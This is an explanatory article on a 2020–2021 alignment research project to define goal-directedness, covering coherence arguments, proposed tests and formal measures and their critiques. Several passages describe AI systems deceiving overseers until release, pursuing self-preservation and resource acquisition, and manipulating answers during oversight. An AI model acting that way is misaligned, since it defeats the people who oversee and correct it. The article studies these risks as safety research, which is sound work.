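# The project to clarify goal-directedness by Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman, 2020–2021

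## What was the project trying to clarify, and why?

Goal-directedness is the property of trying to accomplish a goal, whether or not the system is good at it. Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assumes that a capable enough system would have this property. In 2020 and 2021, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman tried to work out exactly what it is. They worked in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, and published posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where alignment researchers debate in public.

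A fourth member, Sabrina Tang, belonged to the group at the start. Introducing the first batch of posts, Shimi (2020), in *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, gave the group two aims: to formalize the intuitions behind the notion and to find out how it bears on AI safety. Shimi also warned that each post stood for the ideas of its author more than for a consensus. The warning matters for most of what followed, since Shimi alone signed the bulk of it, as the listing in *Goal-Directedness*, a topic page edited by Jon Garcia, Shimi and others, makes plain. The main posts are these:

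- Before June 2020: Shimi, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*
- 3 June 2020: Shimi, *Focus*, on the difference between pursuing a goal and being good at it.
- June 2020: Shimi, *Goal-directedness is behavioral, not structural*.
- Mid-2020: Shimi, *Locality of goals*, on how far from a system one must look to check its goal.
- By 3 July 2020: Campolo, *Goals and short descriptions*, on goals as compressed accounts of behaviour.
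- 16 August 2020: Shimi, *Goal-Directedness: What Success Looks Like*.
- 9 November 2020: Shimi, *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, the case for the project.
- 18 January 2021: Shimi, Campolo and Collman, *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, which drew five tests from existing writing.
- March 2021: Shimi, *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, an attempt at formulas.
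- 2021: Shimi, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, a restatement of the June 2020 position.
- 2021: Shimi, *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, which announced a change of method.

### Shah's starting point

The group took the term "goal-directedness" and the problem from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) recalled entering the field and repeatedly encountering the assumption that any superintelligent AI must maximize some utility function over the long-term future. A utility function gives each state or history of the world a number for how desirable it is. The assumption was hard to question because writers rarely stated it.

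The background to the project included a family of results known as coherence arguments. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. A trader can sell it three swaps in a row, after which it has the fruit it started with and three cents less. An agent that no trader can exploit in such ways must act as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. A superintelligent system would presumably not be exploitable like this, so it would look like a utility maximizer, and many people in the field agreed that utility maximizers are dangerous. Shah accepted the mathematics but denied that it implies such a system has a goal.

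The reason is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that twitches left or right once a second, as a random number generator dictates, produces one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories in ten seconds. Nobody would describe the robot as pursuing a goal, yet its behaviour maximizes the utility function that gives 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to the other 1,023. The same construction works for a whole policy, the rule by which a system chooses its action from what it has observed: U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. As AI Impacts observes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because some utility function ranks that history above all others. So knowing that a system maximizes some utility function tells us nothing about what it will do.

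The robot's utility function is oddly long. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A random sequence of a thousand twitches almost certainly has no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so the shortest program that prints it is about a thousand bits long. A program for the utility function must contain the same sequence in order to check histories against it, so the function is about as complex as the behaviour it copies. By contrast, a function that gives 1 to every won game of chess takes only a few lines, though the play that wins may be very elaborate. Shah did expect a system with an explicitly written utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

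Advanced AI could still have goals. Shah thought that economic efficiency would probably lead developers to goal-directed systems by default. That is a prediction about people and markets, and people can try to make it false, for instance by building a system that follows instructions with common sense, or a collection of services that each work on a task for an hour. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply from AI Impacts, grants that every behaviour maximizes something but still defends the claim in its title. In a comment on Shah's post, Wei Dai was about equally pessimistic about systems with and without goals, and found it confusing even to compare goal-directed agents with corrigible ones, which let people correct them. Shah strongly agreed and called this the biggest downside of trying to build systems without goals.

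The project began with confusion about what goal-directedness means. Shah had asked whether a competitive AI must be goal-directed and whether making it less goal-directed would make it safer, but he had relied on a fuzzy intuition of the property itself.

### Early attempts

Campolo made the most direct use of complexity. In *Goals and short descriptions*, the baseline is a lookup table, which lists an action for every possible observation. A typical table cannot be compressed, so its Kolmogorov complexity is about the number of observations. Campolo compared this with a policy produced by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns from numerical rewards. For example, a system in a maze might receive a small penalty for every square except the exit, where it receives a reward of 1. The procedure that assigns these rewards only has to recognize the exit, so its length does not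 grow with the maze. Neither does the length of a description of the policy as "the result of running this learning algorithm on those rewards", whereas the table needs a new line for every new square. On this view, saying that a system's goal is to leave mazes gives a short description of what it does across many of them.

Campolo also inferred a safety risk. If a short statement of the goal expands into a policy for a vast environment, a small error in the statement can cause an arbitrarily large error in the behaviour.

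Readers found two weak points in using a short description as a test of goal-directedness. One asked about a chess program in the style of AlphaZero, with 100 bytes of code to detect checkmate, 50,000 bytes of training code and a trained network of a billion bytes. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so by that measure the program is 50,000 bytes long even if the training takes a year, and that length is a poor guide to the computation that picks the moves. The test does rule out random twitching, but Shah pointed out that it doesn't rule out the policy that always chooses action A, which is not goal-directed even though hardly anything has a shorter description. Campolo agreed that this policy is not goal-directed, because such a system does nothing to make sure it can still perform A when something gets in its way.

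Shimi started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the method of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On Dennett's view, which *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) later made the basis of a formal measure, we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The prediction is commonly taken to be that the system will reach its goal. Shimi objected that the Go program AlphaGo will consistently lose to the stronger AlphaZero, yet is surely still trying to win.

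Shimi replaced competence with a quantity called focus. His definition treats the goal as a set of states, with a reward of 1 for those states and 0 for all others. A system's focus is inversely proportional to the distance between its policy and the nearest of all the policies that RL could produce from this reward, including the poor ones from early in training. This distance can simply be the number of situations in which the two policies choose differently. A weak player therefore has high focus, because its policy is close to some half-trained one.

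The construction fails if the collection includes policies that have had no training, because every policy is then in it and everything has perfect focus. Shimi suggested requiring a minimum amount of training, perhaps enough to update the value of every state once. Shah objected that the measure would then count an honest mistake as a lack of focus. For example, a person who likes sweet things might bite into an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter, whereas a learner that had already visited every state would have known better. Shimi conceded the point and had no replacement for the condition. Collman objected that a system bent on fetching bananas would also be maximally focused on "fetch bananas or beat me at chess". Shimi proposed discounting goals by their size, since any larger goal that contains the original scores at least as high.

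*Locality of goals* turned from the pursuit of a goal to the goal itself. A goal's locality depends on the size of the smallest ball around the system that contains everything needed to check whether the system has succeeded; the larger the ball, the less local the goal. "My sensor reads 23" is very local, "keep this room at 23 °C" less so, and "no death from cancer anywhere" hardly local at all. Dennett's own example was the thermostat. Its control mechanism could equally regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "goal" concerns only the state of its sensor.

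The distinction bears on a standard argument about AI risk, which concerns convergent instrumental subgoals. These are aims, such as self-preservation and gaining resources, that would help with almost any final goal. A robot that seeks to maximize its twitching over the whole future has reason to guard its motor and secure a supply of electricity, while one that merely twitches has no use for such subgoals. *Locality of goals* links distant goals to these subgoals, and very local goals to a different failure, in which the system tampers with its own input. Shah, summarizing *Locality of goals* for the Alignment Newsletter, used the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that values paperclips anywhere in the universe, as the extreme case of a goal without locality. A commenter doubted that the distance was well defined, because if someone moved the room to the other side of the continent, even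 the thermostat's temperature goal would be far away. Shimi presented the idea as a first exploration and did not claim to have formalized it.

### The case for the work

In November 2020 Shimi argued that nearly every approach to alignment would benefit from a "deconfusion" of goal-directedness. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose director Nate Soares explained it as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Deconfusion can succeed without a complete theory, so Shimi left the form of the result open. It could be a mathematical formalization, a formal or informal decomposition of the concept into simpler parts, or just a list, either of accepted examples with different levels of goal-directedness or of properties and the intuitions they capture.

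The most practical of Shimi's three reasons was to help oversee AI during training. Several proposals rely on a supervisor, human or machine, who watches for bad properties while a system learns, and goal-directedness is a natural one to watch for. For example, in schemes that split a question among many AI helpers, one helper might manipulate the final answer. Manipulation probably requires long-term planning towards a goal, so checking for goal-directedness would help detect it.

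Another reason, which came directly from Shah, was that utility and reward functions are so general that maximizing one reveals little about whether a system follows a goal. A better understanding of goal-directedness might show what structure to add to these functions. Shimi's last reason was mathematical. Theories of agency and of optimization both seem to involve goal-directedness and could use it as a building block or a measure.

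Learned optimizers are a good example. Training searches over possible programs, and it may settle on a program that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. That objective may differ from the one the developers trained for, and a capable enough system might hide the difference until its release. *Risks from Learned Optimization* makes this argument on the assumption that the system explicitly represents its objective internally. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had criticized this assumption, and Tom Everitt had suggested that some of the reasoning might still hold if it were applied to learned goal-directed systems instead. Shimi proposed to identify the properties of goal-directed systems and then check which steps of the argument still hold.

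These uses require different things. Someone re-examining the argument about learned optimizers can work from an informal list of properties. An overseer needs a test that works on an actual trained network, and a list of agreed examples would not be enough for that.

### Behaviour or internal structure?

Goal-directedness can be defined by a system's behaviour or by its internal structure. Under a behavioural definition, two systems that always act alike are equally goal-directed, whatever is inside them. A structural definition depends on a system's internal workings, such as planning or search. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a later post, illustrates the difference with simple abstract machines. A deterministic machine that emulates a non-deterministic one is classed as non-deterministic by its behaviour but deterministic by its mechanism.

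In June 2020 Shimi argued that goal-directedness should depend only on behaviour. The reason for measuring it is to predict whether a system will be safe and competitive, and both depend only on what the system does. If goal-directedness depended on anything else, two systems could be equally safe and equally competitive yet differ in goal-directedness, and the prediction would fail. By "behaviour" Shimi meant everything the system would do in every possible environment, which nobody can observe. Shimi therefore separated defining goal-directedness from computing it. The definition takes the ideal standpoint of someone who knows the complete behaviour. In practice, goal-directedness would be computed from the system's internal structure, such as its source code, because that is usually all there is to work with.

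Ngo disputed the inference with the example of anger. Knowing that people are angry helps us judge whether they are safe to be near, but two equally angry people can be unequally dangerous, for instance because one is tired and goes to bed, so a useful predictor does not have to match what it predicts one for one. Ngo added that defining anger by behaviour would leave out much of what anger is, since people can fantasize about punching someone or feign anger. Shimi replied that the difference between real and feigned anger does not matter to someone who only wants to predict punches, provided the behaviour is the same in all situations. Shimi conceded, however, that the inference itself "probably fails".

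John Wentworth, who was working on a theory of abstraction, found the same gap by asking what causes what. He argued that goal-directedness causes behaviour, which in turn causes danger. A cause may have features that do not show in its effects, so even if danger depends only on behaviour, goal-directedness may not. It would if it came between behaviour and danger in the causal chain. Goal-directedness is also not the only possible cause of danger, since an AI might be dangerous in the way nuclear weapons are, by making large irreversible changes too fast for anyone to stop. Shimi accepted these criticisms too, and resisted only Wentworth's view that the notion matters above all for understanding what humans want. Shimi's questions were about AI, and simpler systems seemed the better place to start.

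The objections defeat Shimi's argument for a behavioural definition but, as Wentworth acknowledged, they do not show that one is impossible. One of Ngo's later examples even fits the division of labour that Shimi had proposed. AlphaGo plays well both with its search procedure and with its evaluation network alone, and it would be difficult to tell from the games that the two versions work differently. Knowing the difference helps to predict their moves in positions not yet seen. But if those moves differ, so does the complete behaviour, and the internal structure has helped us predict that behaviour. Ngo's stronger complaint was that complete behaviour is the wrong basis for a concept. In Ngo's view, two generally intelligent systems that always act alike while thinking differently are so remote from anything we could meet that they should not shape our everyday concepts. Another commenter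 cited a theorem by Stuart Armstrong on inferring values and argued that, by the same logic, behaviour alone fits any goal until one adds some assumption about the system. Shah had raised the same problem, and a behavioural definition needs a source for that assumption.

About a year later, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called the earlier writing confused and defended a narrower claim. When we speak of goal-directedness, we care about a range of possible behaviours, some of them dangerous, and we cannot yet say whether a given behaviour is one we would expect from a goal-directed system. Clarifying that range would be progress even for someone who wants a structural definition, because any such definition has to pick out structures that lead to the right behaviour. This claim no longer depends on the inference that Ngo and Wentworth had faulted. It is also much weaker,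 closer to advice about where to work than to a thesis about what goal-directedness is.

Shimi rejected two readings of the earlier post. The first was that it endorsed behaviourism, the doctrine that we should do without mental states, but Dennett freely ascribes beliefs and desires on the evidence of behaviour and circumstances. The second was that only behaviour can help to check for goal-directedness. Knowing a system's structure is probably the only tractable way to find out what it will do, and *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* adds that one should also consider which beliefs the system would be justified in holding, given its training data and how it learned.

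A commenter asked how the range of behaviours could have any limits, since a goal-directed system might temporarily adopt any behaviour to deceive. Shimi answered that such a system must at some point act towards its goal to achieve it, but was not sure that anyone could detect the deception before then. Shimi's main doubt was whether anyone could formalize the range at all. Shimi had seen no convincing argument that this was impossible, but granted that researchers should turn to other approaches if it proved out of reach.

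## What criteria did the literature review propose, and how did existing definitions fare?

For their *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (January 2021), Shimi, Campolo and Collman collected other people's intuitions instead of relying on their own. They read work in AI alignment, philosophy and neuroscience, picked out five recurring topics, and turned each into a test for proposed definitions. They followed Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, who had suggested that intuitions play the same role in philosophy as experimental data do in science. On this view, a definition should agree with most intuitions in simple cases, and may contradict one only if the others strongly support the definition.

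The three did not necessarily share the intuitions they collected. Shimi later explained that the tests were meant to force anyone defining goal-directedness to discuss these topics, and either get the big intuitions right or explain why they are wrong. The group assumed only that goal-directedness has levels, some of which we can compare, and not that it is all or nothing or forms a single scale.

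### The five tests

One criterion was that goals cannot be just any utility function, because, as Shah observed, every behaviour maximizes some utility function. The group found critics who disputed Shah's reading of the coherence arguments, but none who disputed this point. Ngo had added that we can learn about real systems from the coherence arguments only if we limit preferences to what humans consider relevant. One proposed limit was to admit only simple functions. A LessWrong user called Hoagy suggested admitting only functions whose expected value the system's actions can systematically change. Ngo preferred to drop utility functions and build goals from the system's own concepts, though in 2021 nobody had a reliable way to find such concepts in a trained network. There was some evidence that goals expressed in a more logical form can work in practice. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote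 goals as statements in a planning language, and their program inferred goals from behaviour better than a standard method did. Its inferences were also similar to people's.

Under the explainability criterion, a definition should come with a way to explain systems by their goals, and the more goal-directed a system is, the better these explanations should predict its behavior compared with mechanistic ones. The criterion comes mainly from Dennett, who compared the intentional stance with two others. The physical stance predicts a system from the laws of physics, and the design stance predicts it from what its parts are for, as when an engineer reads a circuit as a set of logic gates. A more abstract stance is justified if it makes predictions more accurate or easier to make. The physicist Max Tegmark drew a similar distinction using a football. Newton's laws explain the ball's flight most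 economically, while the kick is best explained by the player's wish to score. Shah's objection doesn't work against this criterion, because a goal-based explanation has to predict better than the alternatives, not just exist.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this contest into a calculation. A triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A "device" chooses its next move from a table with 24 entries, one for each combination of its last move (four possibilities) and the kind of cell in front of it (six). An "agent" wants to reach one of the balloons and takes a best step towards it with some fixed probability. Both descriptions assign a probability to the moves that the triangle actually made. If an observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

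P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the moves averaged over all the agents and D is the probability averaged over all the devices.

The calculation classified 25 steps of running in circles as the behaviour of a device, at odds of more than 200 million to one. It classified a straight run to the magenta balloon as the behaviour of an agent, at roughly 900 to one. It also favoured an agent for a clumsy route to the blue balloon, at nearly 100,000 to one, although the route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. The balloon was so hard to reach that a table of reflexes explained the route even less well than the agent description did. Neither description explained a hundred random moves well, and the calculation put the probability of a device at 92%.

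Another route headed for one balloon and then turned away to another. The verdict on it depends on which agents the observer thought of beforehand. If they include agents that can change their minds, the observer will conclude that the route almost certainly came from an agent; otherwise, the device is the better explanation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more generally that no measure of goal-directedness is objective and that each shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues had accepted this from the outset, calling their definition relative and their probability subjective. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes their work as the most closely related earlier research.

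A goal-directed system should also generalize, meaning that it adapts its behaviour when its environment changes. Psychologists and neuroscientists have contrasted goal-directed with habitual behaviour for more than fifty years. Ray Dolan and Peter Dayan's survey of that research describes habits as automatic, computationally undemanding and inflexible, and goal-directed control as deliberate, computationally demanding and flexible. Experiments repeatedly show that goal-directed behaviour becomes necessary when a change makes old habits useless. Shah had come close to defining goal-directedness by generalization, saying that we can predict what a goal-directed system will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve its goal. Shimi, Campolo and Collman found nobody who denied the link, at least for reasonably competent systems. Generalization is not always desirable, since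 a learned optimizer may keep pursuing an unintended goal in a new environment.

Unlike the other criteria, far-sightedness appeared almost only in the alignment writing the group reviewed. Dennett and the neuroscientists would count a system that looks one step ahead as goal-directed, but alignment researchers tend to make long-term concern part of the concept. For example, Shah's list of designs without goals includes systems that care only about their supervisor's short-term preferences. This is probably because of the dangers these researchers have in mind. A system has reason to pursue convergent instrumental subgoals, or to deceive its overseers until its release, only if it cares about what happens later. The test requires the timescale of a system's goals to grow with its goal-directedness, but that may describe dangerous goal-directed systems better than goal-directedness itself.

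The last test concerns competence, which the group split into *ideal accomplishment* and *efficiency*. Ideal accomplishment is how far a system can get with its goal, such as whether it can win at chess against a range of opponents. Efficiency is how quickly it gets there, such as how many moves it needs. Goal-directedness should require only enough ideal accomplishment for the goal to show. On Dennett's view, a weak chess player wants to win as much as a strong one does but has worse beliefs about the game. Efficiency, however, should rise with goal-directedness, because taking the intentional stance means assuming the system is rational, and a rational system takes the best route it knows.

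The group doubted the efficiency criterion because of "quantilizers", proposed by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by their likelihood. It then picks at random from the top few per cent by expected utility, rather than always taking the highest-ranked action. Picking from the top tenth makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm from side effects is at most ten times what it would be under that distribution. The design gives up efficiency but is meant to still achieve the goal. If it does, efficiency may have more to do with the dangers of pursuing a goal than with pursuing one.

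This is a reason for doubt but not a refutation. It is not absurd to call a quantilizer somewhat less goal-directed than a maximizer, and MIRI noted that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of base distribution. The 66-step route to the blue balloon raises the same doubt as Taylor's design, since the triangle still looked like an agent despite its detours. But the probability that something is an agent does not measure how goal-directed it is.

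### Why not optimization or agency?

The group considered whether goal-directedness could be equated with optimization. "Optimization" can mean an internal search through possibilities for the best one. Structural definitions of goal-directedness usually require such a search, but Dennett counts a thermostat as an intentional system even though it doesn't search, so equating the two would mean rejecting half of the literature. The alignment researcher Alex Flint applied the word more broadly, to any system that robustly pushes the world into a small set of target states. A growing tree does this but hardly passes the five tests, and an incompetent system with a goal may fail to do it.

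"Agency" overlaps more with goal-directedness, and Ngo used the two words interchangeably, but other definitions of agency add requirements. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, act on them, and follow its own norms. Their definition excludes systems that only optimize a function fixed from outside, which would rule out many systems that AI researchers call agents. Shimi, Campolo and Collman kept goal-directedness because they considered it more tractable.

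### The four proposals

Dennett's intentional stance does well on explanation and generalization, but leaves "goal" as the everyday idea of a desire. The group mainly objected that it is informal. Dennett does not settle how much better a goal-based explanation must be, or whether "better" means more accurate or less effort. This matters because people readily ascribe goals and feelings. For example, users became attached to ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a psychologist by spotting keywords and turning statements into questions.

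Ronny, a commenter on Shah's post, suggested solving this problem by calling a system goal-directed if the most efficient way to describe its behavior is as maximizing a utility function. Goals are then only those utility functions simple enough to describe the system more efficiently than a mechanistic account would. How to measure that simplicity remained open. The group thought Orseau and colleagues had shown that the idea works in toy cases.

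Ngo listed six traits, each a matter of degree: the system understands that it is part of the world (self-awareness), considers many possible plans, judges them by their outcomes, takes account of effects distant in space and time, acts as a unified whole on the plan it judges best, and adapts that plan as circumstances change. The group found no other source that required self-awareness, so they did not make it a test.

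Kosoy's definition is the only one of the four that is fully formal. It uses a prior ζ, which represents beliefs about the environment before any observation, and a utility function U. Let E(π) be the utility to expect from a policy π given those beliefs, and let K stand for Kolmogorov complexity. The Solomonoff prior, ζ₀, covers every computable hypothesis about the environment and gives shorter ones more weight. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some ζ and U such that, for every policy π′,

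if E(π′) ≥ E(π), then K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the beliefs depart from the Solomonoff prior. The first two terms on the right therefore give the number of bits needed to state the beliefs and the utility function. Suppose they add up to 100 bits and g is 50. Then any policy that does at least as well as π, including π itself, needs at least 150 bits, which is 50 more than it takes to state the beliefs and utility function.

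This deals with two cases from the earlier debate. The utility function that copies the twitching robot's behaviour is too long for g to be much above zero. The policy that always chooses action A, which was a counterexample to Campolo's test of short descriptions, is too short for g to be large.

Kosoy also proved that, of two policies with the same ζ and U, the one with the higher g has the higher expected utility. Suppose the first policy has a g of 50 and the second a g of 30, again with 100 bits for ζ and U. Because the second policy's g is below 50, some policy shorter than 150 bits does at least as well as it. No policy that short can match the first, so the second must have lower expected utility. This result provides the link with efficiency that the fifth test requires.

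The criterion of explanation is harder to meet. When no computable policy can match π, g is infinite and π is optimal, so knowing ζ and U tells us how well it will do. But Kosoy noted that such a policy cannot be computable either, so no one could run it as a program. For a finite g, the formula sets only a minimum length for π, and the group objected that a policy could become ever more complicated as g rises. Kosoy had wanted the policy to be much more complex than the goal, because a short goal is then an efficient description of it. But this works only if the goal largely determines what the system does, which it may not do when the policy is less than optimal. Kosoy also offered a version that counts running time, memory and the resources used in training as well as length. This version would count the year of training that Kolmogorov complexity left out in the example of the chess program.

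| Test | Intentional stance (Dennett) | Simple utility functions (Ronny) | Six traits (Ngo) | Goal-directed intelligence (Kosoy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Weak: relies on the everyday idea of desire | Passes, but simplicity has no agreed measure | Goals made of the system's own concepts; hard to assess | Pairs of prior and utility function, with a penalty for complexity |
| Explainability | Strong, by definition | As for Dennett | Good, through planning and judging outcomes | Clear only for infinite g |
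| Generalization | Good | As for Dennett | Good, if the system is competent | Good, in the sense of high expected utility |
| Far-sightedness | Not addressed | Not addressed | Explicit requirement | Not addressed |
| Competence | Fits the test | As for Dennett | No minimum needed; efficiency should follow | Strong link with efficiency |

The group did not score the utility-function version test by test, so most of its column carries over Dennett's results.

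Shimi, Campolo and Collman named the utility-function version and Kosoy's definition as the most promising, but their own scores on the five tests do not support this. Ngo's traits do well on four tests and are merely hard to assess on the fifth, while Kosoy's definition omits far-sightedness and has trouble with explanation. Both favourites are mathematical, or at least have a clear route to becoming so, but formality was not one of the tests. The group's stated reason for marking Ngo down was that the six traits describe how goal-directedness arises more than what it leads a system to do, which was not one of the tests either. Preferring formal definitions and ones that describe effects makes sense for people who want to measure goal-directedness in real systems, but these preferences did more to decide the ranking than the tests did.

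### Reception

Ngo rejected the reason for marking down the six traits. Some definitions help predict how an existing system will behave, given what it has done so far. Others help predict how systems that nobody has built yet will behave, given how people will train them. Ngo thought the second kind more important for the time being, because there was no artificial general intelligence to observe and a deceptive system might behave well for as long as anyone watched. Developers who did build something dangerously goal-directed would also need to know which part of the training had caused it.

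Shimi agreed with the last point but not with the order of work. Shimi wanted a definition that researchers could check by inspecting a system's internals, and that would let them broadly predict what the system will do. They could study which kinds of training produce goal-directedness only after they had such a definition. Shimi added that this inspection might also catch deception during training. Ngo answered that the intentional stance makes no use of inspection, so the objection still held against that proposal, and that definition and examples have to develop together, each correcting the other. This seems right, and it is a problem for the five tests as well as the ranking, since none of the tests covers how a system came to be.

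Shah summarized the review for the Alignment Newsletter, at first presenting the five tests as properties any goal-directed system should have. Shimi objected that the group had extracted the tests from the literature without endorsing them, and Shah reworded the summary. Shah also deleted a sentence that described goal-directedness as commonly behavioural and optimization as internal, after Shimi pointed out that the review covers both behavioural and internal views of each. Shah still preferred whichever definition best supported the arguments about AI risk.

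Mark Xu, working at MIRI under Evan Hubinger, adapted the list in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*. Xu calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and a process that optimizes for the goal. Four of the five properties then become claims about the system's internals: the part that holds the goal should be compact, describing the system in terms of goals should help predict its internal mechanisms, the optimizing process should work in many environments, and the system should pursue its goal efficiently. Xu left out far-sightedness, arguing that far-sighted systems are more dangerous but no more goal-directed. Internally, they may differ from short-sighted systems only in a single number that sets how much weight the future gets.

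Xu also conjectured that, under certain assumptions, systems that behave in a goal-directed way are goal-directed internally. It remained open whether a large enough collection of rules of thumb could reliably achieve complicated goals in varied environments without explicit search.

Shimi broadly agreed with the conjectures for sufficiently competent systems, but pointed out that he had not written the review alone, as Xu had suggested, and that it never claimed all five properties are necessary or equally important. He also noted that Xu had described the debate as mostly behavioural, though Ngo's account is not. Shimi thought far-sightedness belonged more to a system's internal structure than to its behaviour, so he expected a mechanistic account to include it. Xu had used two maze-solvers, one with good rules of thumb and one with a systematic search, to show that different mechanisms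 can produce the same behaviour. Shimi replied that the two would behave alike only in the mazes used for training and testing, and would behave differently somewhere else.

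## Could the criteria be turned into a measure?

In March 2021 Shimi tried to express most of the review's tests as formulas in a post titled *A Behavioral Definition of Goal-Directedness*. He soon rewrote it as *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, explaining that it offered numbers for studying the concept and not a definition of it. Shimi had earlier separated the task of defining goal-directedness from that of computing it. The formulas were part of the first task, so he assumed complete knowledge of the system's behaviour. An observer with that knowledge and unlimited computing power would still face a mass of unstructured information, and the formulas were meant to show what to look for in it.

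### The focus vector

The setting has a finite number of environments, each with a finite set of states. In the basic version, an action taken in a given state always has the same result, though the system may see only part of the state. The system is a program, π, that takes in observations and returns actions. A goal, g, picks out a set of target states in each environment and must be simpler to describe than the system (K(g) < K(π), where K is Kolmogorov complexity). Without this condition, one could run π, see where it ends up and call those states its goal, much as Shah's utility function copied the twitching robot's behavior. The condition excludes such a goal because it has to contain π and so cannot be simpler than π.

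Shimi defined a "focus" for every goal that meets the condition. The focus is a vector of four numbers between 0 and 1 (complexity, generalization, efficiency and explainability) that describes how well the goal fits the system's behaviour.

The complexity score is 1 − 1/K(g), so a goal of 100 bits scores 0.99 and one of 1,000 bits scores 0.999. Shimi used it only to compare goals that score about equally on the other three criteria, as a hint about which one training is more likely to produce.

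Generalization is the share of starting states from which the system reaches the goal, out of those from which the goal is reachable, minus a correction for trivially easy goals. It is averaged over the environments and cannot fall below zero. The correction is 1/m, where m is the number of steps that random behaviour needs before its probability of being in a target state passes some threshold. If there is one environment, the system reaches the goal from 8 of 10 starts, and m is 10, generalization is 8/10 − 1/10 = 0.7. Shimi could not just subtract the probability that random behaviour ever reaches the goal, because in many small environments random behaviour eventually reaches every state.

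Efficiency compares the system with the best policy for the goal. It is the number of steps the best policy needs divided by the number the system takes, averaged over the starts from which the system succeeds. If the system in the example always takes twice as many steps as necessary, its efficiency is 0.5. If one of the eight successful starts is itself a target state, both numbers are zero and the ratio is undefined, so the average has to leave that start out and cover the other seven. Failures are left out too, so a system that succeeds from only one start, by the shortest route, has perfect efficiency. That is a good reason to read efficiency together with the other numbers, as Shimi insisted.

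Explainability is Dennett's intentional stance restated in terms of reinforcement learning. Take a policy μ that RL could produce from a reward for reaching the goal. For each action in each state, μ comes with a value, the total reward to expect after taking that action. At every step one then calculates

deviation = (value of the best action − value of π's action) / value of the best action

and averages the results. The policy μ need not be optimal. It only has to do n times better than random behaviour, because a half-competent policy that moves towards the goal can explain a system's behaviour just as well.

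A separate score, independent of any goal, is the share of the system's actions that the best simple mechanical model predicts correctly. The model's program must be far shorter than the system's own. Subtracting this score from a goal's explainability gives a number between −1 and 1, and a positive result supports the goal as an explanation. Orseau and colleagues had already set up a similar comparison between agents and devices. The mechanical model gets no credit for near misses. If the actions are angles in steps of five degrees, predicting 45° when the actual angle is 50° counts as just as wrong as predicting the opposite direction. Shimi acknowledged that such cases would need a different score.

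Shimi left out far-sightedness. He also had no way to set two of the parameters, the threshold in the triviality correction and the factor n. He guessed 95 per cent for the threshold in a poll attached to the post, but had no idea what n should be. The value of n matters a good deal, because if n is too low, policies with no direction towards the goal can pass as explanations of it.

### Wentworth's objections

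A sufficient statistic summarizes everything in some data that is relevant to a given question. For example, if measurements follow a normal distribution, their average and the average of their squares contain all the information in the measurements about the distribution's mean and variance. Wentworth commented that Shimi had shown at most that his numbers are relevant to goal-directedness. To call them sufficient, Shimi needed to argue that nothing else about the system could matter, and he had not tried. Shimi conceded that there was probably no such argument. He still thought it productive to make the claim and see which questions about goals could not be answered using the numbers.

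Wentworth also objected that Shimi could just as well have used formulas with logarithms or weighted averages, and that if formulas that look equally plausible disagree, at least one of them is wrong. For explainability, suppose μ gives two actions the values 10 and 8, and π takes the worse one. The deviation is (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2. Adding 90 to both values leaves the preference between the actions unchanged, but the deviation is now (100 − 98)/100 = 0.02. So how well the same goal explains the same behaviour can change tenfold depending on where the zero is set.

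The formula also fails on Shimi's own reward, a problem nobody raised in the comments. That reward is −1 for every step spent outside the goal and 0 on arrival, so action values are negative. If the best action leads to the goal in two steps and π's action leads there in four, the values are −2 and −4, and the deviation is (−2 + 4)/(−2) = −1, although every number in the vector should lie between 0 and 1. A perfect match also gives 0, although high explainability should mean a good fit. Dividing instead by the gap between the best and worst values, then subtracting the result from 1, would fix both problems. But other repairs would also work and give different numbers, which is Wentworth's point.

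Wentworth called the numbers proxies, just as presses of an approval button are a proxy for how good an AI's actions are. Proxies break down once people optimize for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. He allowed that a proxy might sometimes be enough for thinking a question through. But the project also aimed to help people oversee AI during training, and an overseer who discards every system with too high a score is optimizing for a low score.

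After a private conversation with Wentworth, Shimi said he agreed. In his summary, the arguments for a formula work like a set of equations, and if many formulas satisfy them, presenting one as the solution is misleading. He began looking for arguments about generalization, efficiency and explainability that only one formula would satisfy.

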